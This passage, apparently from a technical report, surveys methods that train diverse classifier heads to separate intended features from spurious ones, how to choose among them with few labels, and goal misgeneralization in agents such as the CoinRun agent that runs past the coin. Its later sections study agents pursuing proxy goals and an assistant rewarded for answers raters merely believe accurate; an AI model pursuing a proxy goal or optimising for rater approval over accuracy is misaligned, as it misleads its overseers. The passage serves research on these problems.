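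DivDis uses a few labelled target images to pick its better head. The same selection step raised the plain ensemble by only 1.2 points, so DivDis's lead must come from how it trained its heads. The comparison does not show how much of the lead is due to the diversity penalty and how much to the unlabelled images, which the other methods did not use.

DivDis also did best on three other completely correlated tasks, two with photographs of faces and one with pairs of sentences. Across all four tasks, it beat the best of ordinary training, JTT and Group DRO by 7 to 35 points.

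### Images with known features

Artificial images let researchers check which feature a model has learned. Shah and colleagues' images each show a digit above a car or truck. When the digit no longer matched the vehicle as it had in training, DivDis labelled over 75% of vehicles correctly, while ordinary training, JTT and Group DRO stayed at about 50%.

Pagliardini and colleagues ran D-BAT on similar images and on natural ones. The unlabelled inputs came from the same distribution as the test images in one setting and from a different distribution in the other. The table gives test accuracy for ordinary training and for the better of two D-BAT models.

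| What the model has to recognise | Unlabelled inputs like the test images | Unlabelled inputs from elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Digits, when colour also matched in training | 12.3% → 90.2% | 27.1% → 90.1% |
| Garments paired with digits | 52.9% → 94.8% | 52.9% → 89.0% |
| Vehicles paired with digits | 50.0% → 73.3% | 50.0% → 58.0% |
| Tumours at a new hospital (Camelyon17) | 80.3% → 93.1% | 80.3% → 88.8% |
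| Everyday objects in a new style (Office-Home) | 50.4% → 51.1% | 51.7% → 51.7% |
| Birds (original Waterbirds) | 86.0% → 88.7% | not tested |

(The second test with coloured digits used five digits instead of ten, which is why ordinary training scored higher there.)

On the vehicle images, D-BAT kept only about a third of its improvement over guessing when the unlabelled images paired digits with frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks. These images are less suitable because a second model can disagree about a frog with a model that reads the digit, without learning what distinguishes a car from a truck.

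The four-tile images are harder because four features predict the label in training: a digit, a house number, a garment and a vehicle. Teney and colleagues tested models on four sets of images, each with only one informative tile. For each collection of models, the table shows the best accuracy any model reached on each set. The DivDis figures come from Lee and colleagues' own experiments.

| Method | Models | Digit | House number | Garment | Vehicle |
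| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient alignment (2021) | 128 | 98.7% | 84.9% | 71.6% | 61.5% |
| DivDis | 4 | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Independence on the manifold (2022) | 8 | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 8 | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Trained with only that tile informative | 1 | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Ordinary training scored about 99% on the digit and 50% on the other features. After fine-tuning, the 2022 method found all four features and used them almost as well as models trained for each one. DivDis's four heads barely found the vehicle, but DivDis worked better on larger images. When Lee and colleagues doubled the images' width and height, 16 models trained with the 2021 method learned only the digit, while DivDis still scored 73.0% on house numbers.

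Each score comes from the model that did best on that test set, so the scores show that a collection contains a good model, but not that a developer could identify it.

### Natural data

All three groups tested their methods on Camelyon17, the tissue images on which Miller and colleagues had found that accuracy at familiar hospitals was a poor predictor of accuracy at a new one. DivDis reached 90.4% at the new hospital. The best of five competing methods that also used unlabelled images reached 86.7%, and the others scored between 67.7% and 77.9%. Access to unlabelled data alone therefore probably does not explain DivDis's results.

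Teney and colleagues retrained only a linear classifier on frozen features, and their best model raised accuracy from a lower baseline of 68.4% to 82.5%. This gain of 14 points is about as large as D-BAT's 13. It also shows that the frozen network had already extracted useful features that its original classifier did not use. However, the accuracies of their 12 models fell both above and below the baseline, and Teney and colleagues assumed perfect selection. Part of the gain therefore comes from picking the best model using test results that a developer would not have.

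DivDis failed on the original version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The model has to recognise hair colour, and gender is the spurious feature. The training data in this version, unlike that in Waterbirds-CC, includes exceptions to the spurious pattern.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds, original | CelebA, original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DivDis, tuned on worst-group accuracy | 85.6% | 55.0% |
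| JTT, tuned on worst-group accuracy | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| DivDis, tuned on average accuracy | 81.0% | 55.0% |
| JTT, tuned on average accuracy | 62.5% | 40.6% |

Tuning means choosing settings such as the weight of the diversity penalty. To tune on worst-group accuracy, a developer must already know the spurious feature and have labelled examples of every combination of that feature and the label. With this information, JTT is clearly better on CelebA, probably because it learns directly from the exceptions, whereas DivDis gives them no special weight. Without it, DivDis is better on both datasets, although 55.0% is still a poor result.

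### What the unlabelled inputs have to contain

The successes on completely correlated data all relied on unlabelled inputs that separated the features. If the target set had contained no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water, the heads would have had no inputs on which to disagree, because the labelled data determines their predictions for waterbirds on water and landbirds on land.

Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, measured how much the mix of unlabelled inputs matters. They define the spurious ratio r as the share of these inputs on which the spurious predictor gives the right answer. At r = 1, the spurious feature always points to the right answer, as it does in completely correlated training data. At r = 0.5 it carries no information, and at r = 0 it always points to the wrong answer.

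On the digits and vehicles, D-BAT did best at r = 0 and DivDis at r = 0.5. Accuracy was up to 30 points lower at other values of r, and it fell to chance for both methods as r approached 1. Changing the weight of the diversity penalty did not compensate for a bad value of r.

When r is below 0.5, DivDis's heads have to agree on some ambiguous photographs to stay independent, and a short calculation shows how many. Suppose one head uses the ground and answers "cow" half the time. If the second head also answers "cow" half the time, the two are independent when they agree on exactly half of the target photographs. They already agree on the familiar ones, which make up a share r. To reach one half in total, they also have to agree on this share of the ambiguous photographs:

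(½ − r) / (1 − r)

The ground predictor is wrong about every ambiguous photograph, so the second head is wrong wherever it agrees.

| Spurious ratio r | Ambiguous photographs that the second head gets wrong |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 33% |
| 0.5 | 0% |

Benoit and colleagues prove the corresponding result for straight-line classifiers on a plane. They also prove that at r = 0.5, a strong enough disagreement term makes D-BAT's second model contradict the first even on familiar inputs, so it misclassifies its own training data. The damage can be smaller in practice, since D-BAT scored its 73.3% on vehicles using unlabelled images with r = 0.5.

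The exact mix also mattered less on a completely correlated version of the CelebA task. The table gives average accuracy for D-BAT and for a version of DivDis that trains its models one after another.

| Spurious ratio r | D-BAT | DivDis, sequential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.8% | 86.1% |
| 1 | 74.6% | 73.2% |

Each method did best where the theory predicts, but moving from one method's ideal mix to the other's lowered performance by less than two points. Removing the missing combinations altogether lowered it by between 8 and 13 points.

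Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating r and using the estimate to combine the two penalties, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable mix. r is the accuracy of the spurious predictor on the unlabelled inputs. If ordinary training has produced that predictor, a developer can label 100 of those inputs at random and count how many the predictor gets right. If it gets 50 right, the estimate of r is 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.05. But this requires someone who can label the inputs, and if there are several spurious features, each has its own r.

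### The choice of network

Benoit and colleagues then tried both methods with ten combinations of network design and pretraining. The table shows worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds-CC for six of them. A ViT (vision transformer) is a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches. The pretraining used ImageNet photographs with or without their labels.

| Network and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, best head |
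| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| ResNet-50, with labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ResNet-50, without labels (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ViT, with labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT, without labels (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ViT, without labels (Dino) | 9.2% | 47.6% | 11.2% |

Both methods did best with the ResNet-50 pretrained on labelled photographs, which their inventors had also used. Even with this model, DivDis scored 70.5%, compared with 82.4% in the original paper. Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the dataset and turned off DivDis's usual random alterations of the training images, so the figures are not directly comparable. With the ViT pretrained on labels, DivDis did worse than ordinary training.

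On Office-Home, which has 65 categories of everyday objects, the network mattered more than the method. Switching from the ResNet-50 to the ViT, both pretrained with labels, raised the accuracy of ordinary training from 58.3% to 75.9%. D-BAT then added 3.3 points, while DivDis lowered accuracy by about 5 points. A network's accuracy on ImageNet did not reliably predict how well it would work with either method.

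The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues split the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five and used the groups as the intended labels. They also labelled the same photographs in two artificial ways, one that a simple fully connected network learns easily and one that a ResNet-18 learns easily. They trained D-BAT only on photographs where all three labellings agreed, then varied the unlabelled set.

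| Unlabelled photographs | Fully connected network | ResNet-18 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The fully connected network's easy labelling is always wrong, the other right half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet-18's easy labelling is always wrong, the other right half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT worked when the unlabelled photographs contradicted the shortcut the first model had learned. A developer who doesn't know which shortcut her network has learned cannot choose such photographs on purpose. Benoit and colleagues built this dataset to produce the reversal, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

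The networks in these experiments are small by 2026 standards, and ImageNet is a small pretraining set. The results show that pretraining affects which alternatives the methods find, but not whether much larger pretrained models would be more dependable.

### More heads do not fix a poor choice

When two heads miss the intended feature, training more may not help. Benoit and colleagues tried up to five with the second-best network for each method and found no meaningful improvement. On Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT's second model scored 57.1%, and its third, fourth and fifth scored around 45%. DivDis's best head stayed between 48% and 52%.

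On a yes-or-no question, a third D-BAT model cannot contradict both of two models that already contradict each other. DivDis does not have that limit, but its accuracy fell as the number of heads rose towards 64. Benoit and colleagues suspect that the penalty, which averages over all pairs of heads, becomes hard to optimise. A different formula might therefore work better.

Extra heads can help when there are more features to find. On the four-tile images, DivDis scored higher on every tile with four heads than with two, and its house-number accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.1%. Waterbirds-CC has only one deliberately added spurious feature, so two heads should be enough if the network can learn to recognise the birds.

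### A million ways to answer twenty questions

Even with many heads, a developer can see only a tiny fraction of the ways to label new inputs that are consistent with the training data. Suppose the target set contains 20 ambiguous inputs, each with two possible answers. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 ways to label them. A sufficiently flexible network can produce any of these while fitting the training data, but a developer who trains two heads sees at most two of them.

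Accepting an approximately correct head doesn't help much. Each head's labelling is within two answers of 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 labellings, including itself. To guarantee that some head gets at least 18 of the 20 answers right, whatever the truth is, a developer would need at least 1,048,576 / 211, or about 4,970 heads.

Making the heads differ from one another provides no guarantee either. Suppose there are four ambiguous photographs and all of them show cows. Here are seven possible heads:

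| Head | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | camel | camel | camel | camel | 0 |
| B | cow | camel | cow | camel | 2 |
| C | camel | cow | camel | cow | 2 |
| D | cow | cow | camel | camel | 2 |
| E | camel | camel | cow | cow | 2 |
| F | cow | camel | camel | cow | 2 |
| G | camel | cow | cow | camel | 2 |

Any two of these heads agree on at most two of the four photographs, so the collection is diverse, but none of the heads does better than guessing. Benoit and colleagues prove the general version with a construction from error-correcting codes. For N ambiguous inputs, there can be 2N − 1 heads such that any two agree on at most half of the inputs and each is right on at most half. With 20 inputs, there can be 39 such heads.

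In real training, the network's design, its pretraining and its tendency to learn simple patterns determine which few labellings the heads produce. If the 20 ambiguous photographs all show cows on sand, a predictor that uses only the animal gives all 20 the same label, and so does one that uses only the ground. If the developer assumes that the right rule depends on only one of these features, only two of the million possible labellings remain. The diversity penalty does not include this assumption, so it has to come from the network's design, pretraining and tendency to learn simple patterns.

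### Are the heads meaningful alternatives?

Benoit and colleagues tested whether heads label unfamiliar images systematically. They trained two new networks, with different starting weights, on a head's answers as if these were correct labels, then measured how often the two networks agreed on further images. The networks should agree more often if the head's answers follow a pattern that networks can learn than if the answers are arbitrary.

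| Source of the labels | Agreement, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intended labels | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random answers on unfamiliar images | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The heads' answers were about as learnable as the intended labels, so they were not arbitrary, but they matched those labels poorly. Without pretraining, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 7 to 10 points above guessing, and worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was well below guessing. With ImageNet pretraining, agreement on Waterbirds was 0.86 for both methods, and worst-group accuracy rose to 59.1% for D-BAT and 81.3% for DivDis. A developer therefore cannot use agreement to determine whether a head has learned the rule she wanted.

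The test also does not show that a person could understand the rule. Benoit and colleagues took the test from earlier research, which found many labellings of CIFAR-10 that networks learn well but that do not match any human category. A head could follow one of these labellings. It would be a genuine alternative, because the data allows it and a network can learn it, but a developer who looked at the head's answers might see no pattern.

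The best evidence that heads can represent recognisable alternatives comes from images with known features. In Teney and colleagues' four-tile experiments, different models specialised in different tiles. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. On an image of a digit above a vehicle, it highlighted the digit for one head and the vehicle for the other, although both heads gave the same label.

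The evidence from natural images is weaker. Teney and colleagues trained three models to answer yes-or-no questions about photographs. Their method reduced the average rank correlation between the models' Grad-CAM maps from 0.68 to 0.59, so the models relied on somewhat different parts of the images. The best model's accuracy on questions with unusual answers rose from 66.5% to 72.5%.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on detecting a collapsed lung in chest X-rays, a task with a known shortcut. Many patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, a tube that treats the condition, so a model can detect the drain instead of the disease. DivDis raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.737 for patients without a drain and lowered it from 0.904 to 0.902 for patients with one. The selected head apparently relied a little less on the drain, but it was still much better at detecting the disease in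 patients who were already being treated, so the two heads had not cleanly separated the drain from the disease.

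## Once hypotheses disagree, how is one chosen?

Disambiguation needs information that the training labels did not contain, so it is a separate step from training the heads. It can take much less work than the original labelling, because the developer only has to choose among a few trained predictors.

### Labels or a look at what each head uses

Lee and colleagues describe three ways to make the choice in DivDis. In active querying, the developer labels the target inputs on which the heads disagree most. DivDis ranks every target input by the total distance between the heads' outputs:

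Σᵢ≠ⱼ | fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x) |

If one head gives a cow on sand a 0.95 probability of being a cow and the other gives it 0.05, the outputs differ by 0.90. For a cow on grass, the outputs might be 0.96 and 0.94, a difference of 0.02. The developer labels the m inputs with the largest differences and keeps the head that gets the most of them right.

In random querying, she instead labels a random sample of the target inputs. She can do this before training because the sample does not depend on the heads, but she will waste many labels on familiar inputs on which the heads agree.

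She can also choose a head without target labels by inspecting the heads with Grad-CAM and keeping the one that used the right part of a training image. One training image was enough for the images of a digit above a vehicle, because the researchers knew the vehicle was the intended feature. Lee and colleagues suggest automating the comparison with datasets in which people have already outlined the objects. Inspection would help less if both features occupied the same pixels, as an animal's shape and fur colour do, because Grad-CAM shows only where the evidence is.

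### How many labels does the choice take?

On the digit-and-vehicle images, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better of two heads, and 32 randomly chosen labels also worked. Lee and colleagues also tested several methods with 4 to 128 labelled target images on the completely correlated versions of Waterbirds and CelebA. DivDis with 4 labels beat two alternatives with 128. One alternative added the labelled images to ordinary training, and the other retrained only the network's final layer on a set balanced across the groups.

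DivDis needed 32 times fewer labels because it only had to choose between two heads, which takes a single bit of information, whereas the alternatives had to learn the intended feature from the new labels. Its total data needs were not 32 times smaller, because it had already used unlabelled target images to find that feature. Choosing a head also doesn't improve it, so if neither head has learned to recognise the animal, more labels for selection won't help.

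Lee and colleagues prove a bound on the number of random labels needed. Let Δ (delta) be the difference between the error rates of the best and second-best heads on the target inputs. If every head's measured error is within Δ/2 of its true error, the best head will come out ahead. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average strays from its expected value, puts the chance that a particular head misses this range at no more than 2e^(−mΔ²/2) after m labels. For N heads, the chance that any of them misses it is at most N times as large. Setting that total equal to an acceptable failure rate δ and solving for m gives

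m = 2 ln(2N/δ) / Δ²

Suppose half the target photographs are ambiguous, the animal head is always right, and the ground head is wrong about every ambiguous photograph. Then N = 2 and Δ = 0.5. For a 95% chance of choosing correctly, the bound is 2 ln(80)/0.25 ≈ 35.1, or 36 labels.

She needs fewer labels than this. One ambiguous photograph is enough to decide, and five random photographs have a 97% chance of including at least one. The bound is still useful because it shows that the number of heads matters much less than the share of ambiguous photographs. Going from 2 heads to 64 raises the bound only from 36 to 63 labels. If just 10% of the photographs are ambiguous, Δ falls to 0.1 and the bound rises to 877 labels, although active querying still needs only one.

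### What mistaken labels cost

Now suppose each label is wrong with probability η (eta), regardless of what the heads answered. A head with true error rate l then appears to have an error rate of η + (1 − 2η)l. The apparent gap between the heads shrinks to (1 − 2η)Δ, so the bound grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)².

| Mistaken labels | Apparent gap between the heads | Random labels required by the bound |
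| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.5 | 36 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 55 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 98 |
| 30% | 0.2 | 220 |
| 40% | 0.1 | 877 |

Active querying becomes less reliable too. If 20% of labels are wrong, a single label on a photograph the heads disagree about picks the wrong head 20% of the time. Taking the majority of seven such labels reduces this to about 3%. Even when the label is correct, an imperfect head can also cause the wrong choice. If the better head is right about only 80% of the disputed photographs, a single correct label will favour the worse head 20% of the time.

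These figures assume that mistakes are independent and equally likely on every input. Active querying may violate this, since the inputs on which heads disagree most could also be the hardest for people to label. According to *Active Learning with a Noisy Annotator* (2025), researchers have rarely studied label noise in active learning, in which the learner chooses which examples people label.

### Where the idea comes from

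*Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (Cohn, Atlas and Ladner, 1994) builds on the version space, the set of all concepts consistent with the examples seen so far. This corresponds to the near-optimal set with no errors allowed on those examples. The paper defines a region of uncertainty as the set of inputs on which at least two members of the version space disagree. A label for an input outside this region rules out no concepts, so the method requests labels only for inputs inside it.

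Nobody can list the version space of a neural network, so Cohn and colleagues approximated it with two networks. Both learned the labelled examples. One also trained on random unlabelled points marked as negative, and the other on such points marked as positive, with weaker updates so that the real labels took priority. The first network learned a narrow version of the concept and the second a broad one, and the researchers requested labels where the two differed. The method anticipated DivDis's heads by almost thirty years, although it separates narrow concepts from broad ones rather than one feature from another.

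A simpler method requests labels wherever a single network's output is between 0.1 and 0.9. In one test comparing it with the two-network method, the concept consisted of two separate triangles, and the first random sample missed one of them. After ten rounds of label requests, the single-network method had still missed that triangle, because the network's output there was outside this range. The two-network method gave more modest gains on a practical problem, predicting whether an electrical power system was secure. With 2,500 labelled examples, it reduced the error from 4.82% to 4.21%.

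Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky, in *Query by Committee*, drew several models at random from the version space and asked about an input for which half of them output yes and half output no. With a large committee, each answer cuts the version space in half, providing one bit of information. In their simplest example, a learner finds a number between 0 and 1 by asking whether it is above or below a chosen point. Ten questions that each halve the remaining interval shrink it to a width of about 0.001, while ten questions at random points leave an average width of about 0.17.

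Freund, Seung and colleagues (1992) showed in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* that even a committee of two makes the prediction error fall exponentially with the number of queries, provided that the information gained per query stays above some positive minimum. However, Seung and colleagues point out that as the error falls, the time spent searching random inputs for one that causes disagreement grows in inverse proportion to the error.

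A committee of this kind is a random sample of the version space, while DivDis trains its heads to disagree. An even split among DivDis's heads on an example therefore doesn't mean that labeling that example will eliminate half of the near-optimal set.

Choosing questions whose answers each eliminate half of the remaining hypotheses reduces the number of labels needed only if the hypotheses link the label of one input to the labels of others. If the animal rule and the ground rule are the only possibilities, one label for a cow on sand determines all the rest. But if every labelling of twenty ambiguous photographs is possible, the developer still has to label all twenty, even though each answer eliminates half of the labellings that remain.

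*Theory of Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2014) gives a geometric example of the same difficulty. Points inside an unknown rectangle are positive and all others are negative. If every label so far is negative, a tiny rectangle around any unlabelled point is still possible, so the region of disagreement is the whole plane except for the labelled points. Each further negative label removes only one point.

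A quantity called the disagreement coefficient distinguishes the easy cases from the hard ones. As *Agnostic Active Learning Without Constraints* (2010) defines it, for the best hypothesis h*,

θ = the largest value, over all r > 0, of P(X is in DIS(h*, r)) / r

The distance between two hypotheses is how often their answers differ, and DIS(h*, r) is the set of inputs on which some hypotheses within distance r of h* disagree. In the number-finding game, the hypotheses within r of the true number disagree on a stretch of width 2r, and dividing that width by r gives a θ of 2. When the true rectangle is empty, tiny rectangles within distance r of it together cover the whole plane, however small r is. The ratio is therefore 1/r, which grows without limit as r shrinks.

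A flexible neural network raises the same problem as the rectangle case if it can represent "the intended rule, except in this one situation" for every possible situation, because each label then rules out only one exception. Cohn and colleagues warned that a large network's region of uncertainty may cover all inputs until the network has learned the concept well. *Interactive Machine Learning* (2025) extends disagreement-based querying to neural networks, but the number of labels needed still depends on how quickly the region of disagreement shrinks.

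If labels can be wrong, a single wrong label might eliminate the best hypothesis. *The Cost of Replicability in Active Learning* (2024) describes a more cautious algorithm, A², which estimates a range for each hypothesis's error rate and eliminates a hypothesis only if its range lies entirely above another hypothesis's range.

### When the right hypothesis is missing

People discussing robust concept learning on forums have argued that this kind of querying fails gracefully only if the set of hypotheses includes the right one. If it does, and no mistaken answer removes the right hypothesis, the questions either identify it or leave several candidates, in which case the system can report that it is uncertain. If the right hypothesis is missing, the questions can leave a single wrong one that no answer contradicts.

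For example, suppose the developer wants to count grazing cattle, so the positive label means "a cow on grass". One head uses only the animal and the other uses only the ground. She labels a cow on sand as negative, which eliminates the animal head. Only the ground head remains, so there is no disagreement left to ask her about, but this head will count every camel on grass as a grazing cow.

DivDis always returns the head with the highest accuracy, even if that accuracy is poor, so a developer should check how well the chosen head did. She should also label some random target inputs, because disagreement cannot reveal errors that all the heads share. If the chosen head is wrong on about 10% of the target inputs, labeling 29 at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error.

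### Acting without an answer

If nobody can supply a label in time, the system could abstain whenever its hypotheses disagree, but this may make it nearly useless. For example, two independent heads that each answer "cow" half the time disagree on half of the target inputs, so the system would answer only the other half. Abstaining can also be harmful, for instance if the system controls a patient's ventilator.

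Deferring to a person keeps the system useful but takes that person's time. If a system handles 10,000 cases a day, its heads disagree on 10% of them, and each takes a minute to review, the reviews take almost 17 hours a day. Some of this reviewing is temporary, since the answers may show which head to keep.

The system can also act on all the hypotheses at once. This is easy when they are compatible. For example, a game-playing agent unsure whether it should fetch a coin or reach the end of the level can do both. When the hypotheses conflict, the system needs a rule for combining them. Suppose an assistant faces a question too hard for its raters to check. One candidate reward, R₁, scores the answer's accuracy, and another, R₂, scores how accurate a rater would think the answer was. The scores here are invented for illustration.

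| Action | R₁ | R₂ | Average | Worse of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a confident guess | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Give a qualified answer | 4 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |
| Decline to answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The confident guess has the highest average score, but it scores nothing if accuracy was the intended goal. Choosing the answer whose worse score is highest selects the qualified answer instead, which guarantees at least 4 points but gives up 5 if R₂ was the intended reward.

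Averaging also requires the developer to decide how likely each reward is to be the intended one. The guess has the higher average only if R₂'s weight is above 4/9 (about 44%), and the training data gives her no basis for choosing that weight because both rewards fit it equally well. The result also depends on the scale of the scores. Halving every R₂ score leaves R₂'s ranking of the actions unchanged, but the qualified answer then has the higher average, 3.25 to 2.5. Data that records only which outcomes people preferred doesn't determine the scale.

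The worst-case rule needs no weights, but the developer must still put the rewards on a common scale with a common zero. Adding 6 to every R₁ score changes neither reward's ranking, yet the rule then selects the confident guess, whose lower score is now 6, over the qualified answer, whose lower score is 5. The rule is also very sensitive to implausible hypotheses. If the developer adds a third reward that gives −10 to any answer and 0 to silence, the assistant declines to answer, however unlikely that reward is. A flexible network's near-optimal set contains many such functions, so applying the rule to the whole set could forbid almost everything.

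The same table shows how much a person's answer about which reward is intended would be worth. If the two rewards are equally likely, always guessing earns an average of 5 points under the intended reward. An assistant that knew which reward was intended would earn 10 or 4, for an average of 7, so a reliable answer is worth 2 points. If the answer is wrong with probability η, its value falls to 2 − 4.5η. At η = 20% it is worth 1.1 points, and above about 44% it is worth nothing, because the assistant would do best to guess regardless of the person's answer.

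### Can the overseer answer the question?

The simplest case is a question that the overseer, the person whose judgement guides the system, can answer correctly. Examples include whether a cow on sand is a cow, or a hard arithmetic problem if the overseer has a calculator. If the overseer makes occasional mistakes, the only effect is that more labels are needed.

An overseer may instead be consistently wrong. A rater who finds confident guesses convincing will keep giving answers that favour R₂, even if the developer wanted accuracy. If 80% of the answers on disputed inputs favour the wrong hypothesis, a developer who relies on one label will choose it 80% of the time, and one who takes the majority of seven will choose it 97% of the time. More labels make the wrong choice more likely and make it look more certain. Asking the same rater again won't expose the problem, because consistent answers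 look the same whether they are right or wrong. The developer needs a different kind of evidence, such as a biopsy when the labels are a doctor's readings of photographs.

On other questions, the overseer has no settled view. For example, someone who has never considered whether an assistant helping with a memoir should correct a harmless false memory might answer differently depending on how the question is worded. In a dataset, such answers look like labels that are randomly wrong almost half the time, and the bound grows without limit as the error rate approaches 50%. But the formula for mistaken labels assumes that there is a correct answer to recover, and here there may not be one yet. If the developer relies on a single label, the system's behavior in every similar case depends on how that one question happened to be worded.

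She would do better to keep both hypotheses and have the system defer or act cautiously until people have thought the question through. If their answers converge, she can use them as labels. Otherwise she has to decide whose view the system should follow, and collecting more labels won't settle that either. Overseers may be in the same position when a system describes a situation in an unfamiliar ontology, and they could struggle even to understand the question.

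## Can the methods separate an intended goal from a proxy?

An agent, a system that takes a series of actions, can face the same ambiguity as a classifier. If two goals would have earned the same rewards in training, those rewards cannot determine which goal the agent will pursue in a new environment.

### The right skills and the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts an agent's policy so that its actions earn more reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues distinguished two ways such an agent can fail in a new environment. It may stop acting sensibly, for instance by getting stuck in a corner, or it may keep its skills but use them for a goal other than the one its designers rewarded. Langosco and colleagues call the second failure goal misgeneralization.

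To make the distinction formal, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ (tau), the record of what the policy did:

p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) η(d)

The first sum gives the probability of the trajectory if it came from an agent pursuing some goal R, averaged over possible goals with prior weights η. The second gives its probability if it came from a "device", a fixed rule d that pursues no goal. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent exceeds p_device on average.

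Langosco and colleagues worked in a small grid, where they could compute how probable a policy's behaviour was if the policy was an agent and if it was a device. One policy always walked to the place where the goal had been in training. The negative log-probability of its behaviour was 14.1 as an agent and 30 as a device, so it was far more likely to be an agent. Another policy had memorised a single route and behaved randomly elsewhere, and they calculated only a 7% probability that it was an agent. In large environments nobody can compute these probabilities, so researchers have to judge from the policy's behaviour.

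In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the definition to systems trained without reinforcement learning and added the condition that the system must be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further tuning would enable it to do the task well. In one of their examples, they prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten dialogues in which a computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they gave it "6 + 2", which has no unknowns, it output "What's 6?" before giving an answer. The ten dialogues fit both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask something before answering".

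Neither definition requires a mistake in the training reward. The near-optimal set can contain both the intended goal and the proxy, and training may return the proxy.

### A coin at the end of every level

CoinRun is a platform video game with automatically generated levels. The agent starts on the left and has to get past monsters and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

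The researchers also examined the two parts of the trained system separately. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave high values to positions near the end of the level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference across 950 images. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the actor, which chooses the actions, continued right through it all 114 times it got there, even though the critic gave the highest value to the position just before the wall. The training levels were therefore consistent with at least three goals (reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right), and the actor and critic had learned different ones.

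Whether a goal has misgeneralized depends on what the designers wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which is a failure only if the designers wanted it to find lines rather than yellow things.

### Faces with words on them

Aligned AI, a British startup founded by Rebecca Gorman and Stuart Armstrong, built an image benchmark around this kind of ambiguity. In HappyFaces, every labelled picture shows either a smiling face with the word "HAPPY" written on it or an unsmiling face with the word "SAD". The unlabelled pictures include all four combinations of expression and word. A method has to produce one classifier for the expression and another for the word, without seeing a label for any picture in which the two conflict.

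Either classifier could be the one a developer wants. For a smiling face marked "SAD", the correct answer is "happy" if she wants to recognise emotions and "SAD" if she wants to read printed text. In the second case, the classifier that looks at the face has misgeneralized.

The benchmark varies the mix rate, the share of unlabelled pictures in which the face and the word conflict. This equals 1 − r, where r is the spurious ratio used by Benoit and colleagues. Low mix rates are harder because they provide fewer examples that separate the two features. Aligned AI reported that its method, then unpublished, scored 0.925 at a mix rate of 10% and averaged 0.903 over mix rates from 0% to 30%. It compared the method with DivDis, which works best at mix rates near 50%.

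The floor for these scores is 0.75, because two classifiers that both rely on the word would get 100% on words and 50% on expressions, for an average of 75%. A score of 0.925 is 70% of the way from that floor to a perfect score.

The task is also narrower than the problem it represents. The unlabelled pictures fall into four groups, so a program could sort them into four clusters, find the two that match the labelled pictures, and label the other two in both possible ways. This could work only because the designers built exactly two features into the pictures.

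Aligned AI also tried its technology on photographs. In an old and probably untrue story, the Pentagon trained a network to detect tanks and found that it had learned to recognise the weather. Leask, Armstrong and Gorman recreated the dataset in the post *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, with tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark ones. An ordinary classifier relied on brightness, and their algorithm produced a second classifier that relied on the tank. They displayed the two photographs on which the classifiers disagreed most, and these were enough to show a person what each had learned. The post gives no accuracy figures, and when a reader asked for technical details, the reply was that a paper was forthcoming.

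### Two candidate rewards for CoinRun

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, applied the company's method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), to the agent that runs past the coin. The procedure had five steps:

1. Record rewarded and unrewarded situations in training levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end. Each record consists of the last two images and a grey bar whose shade shows the agent's action.
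2. Let the agent explore 50 new levels with the coin in random places, moving mainly right, and save the images from the first 50 time steps. The agent gets no reward information here.
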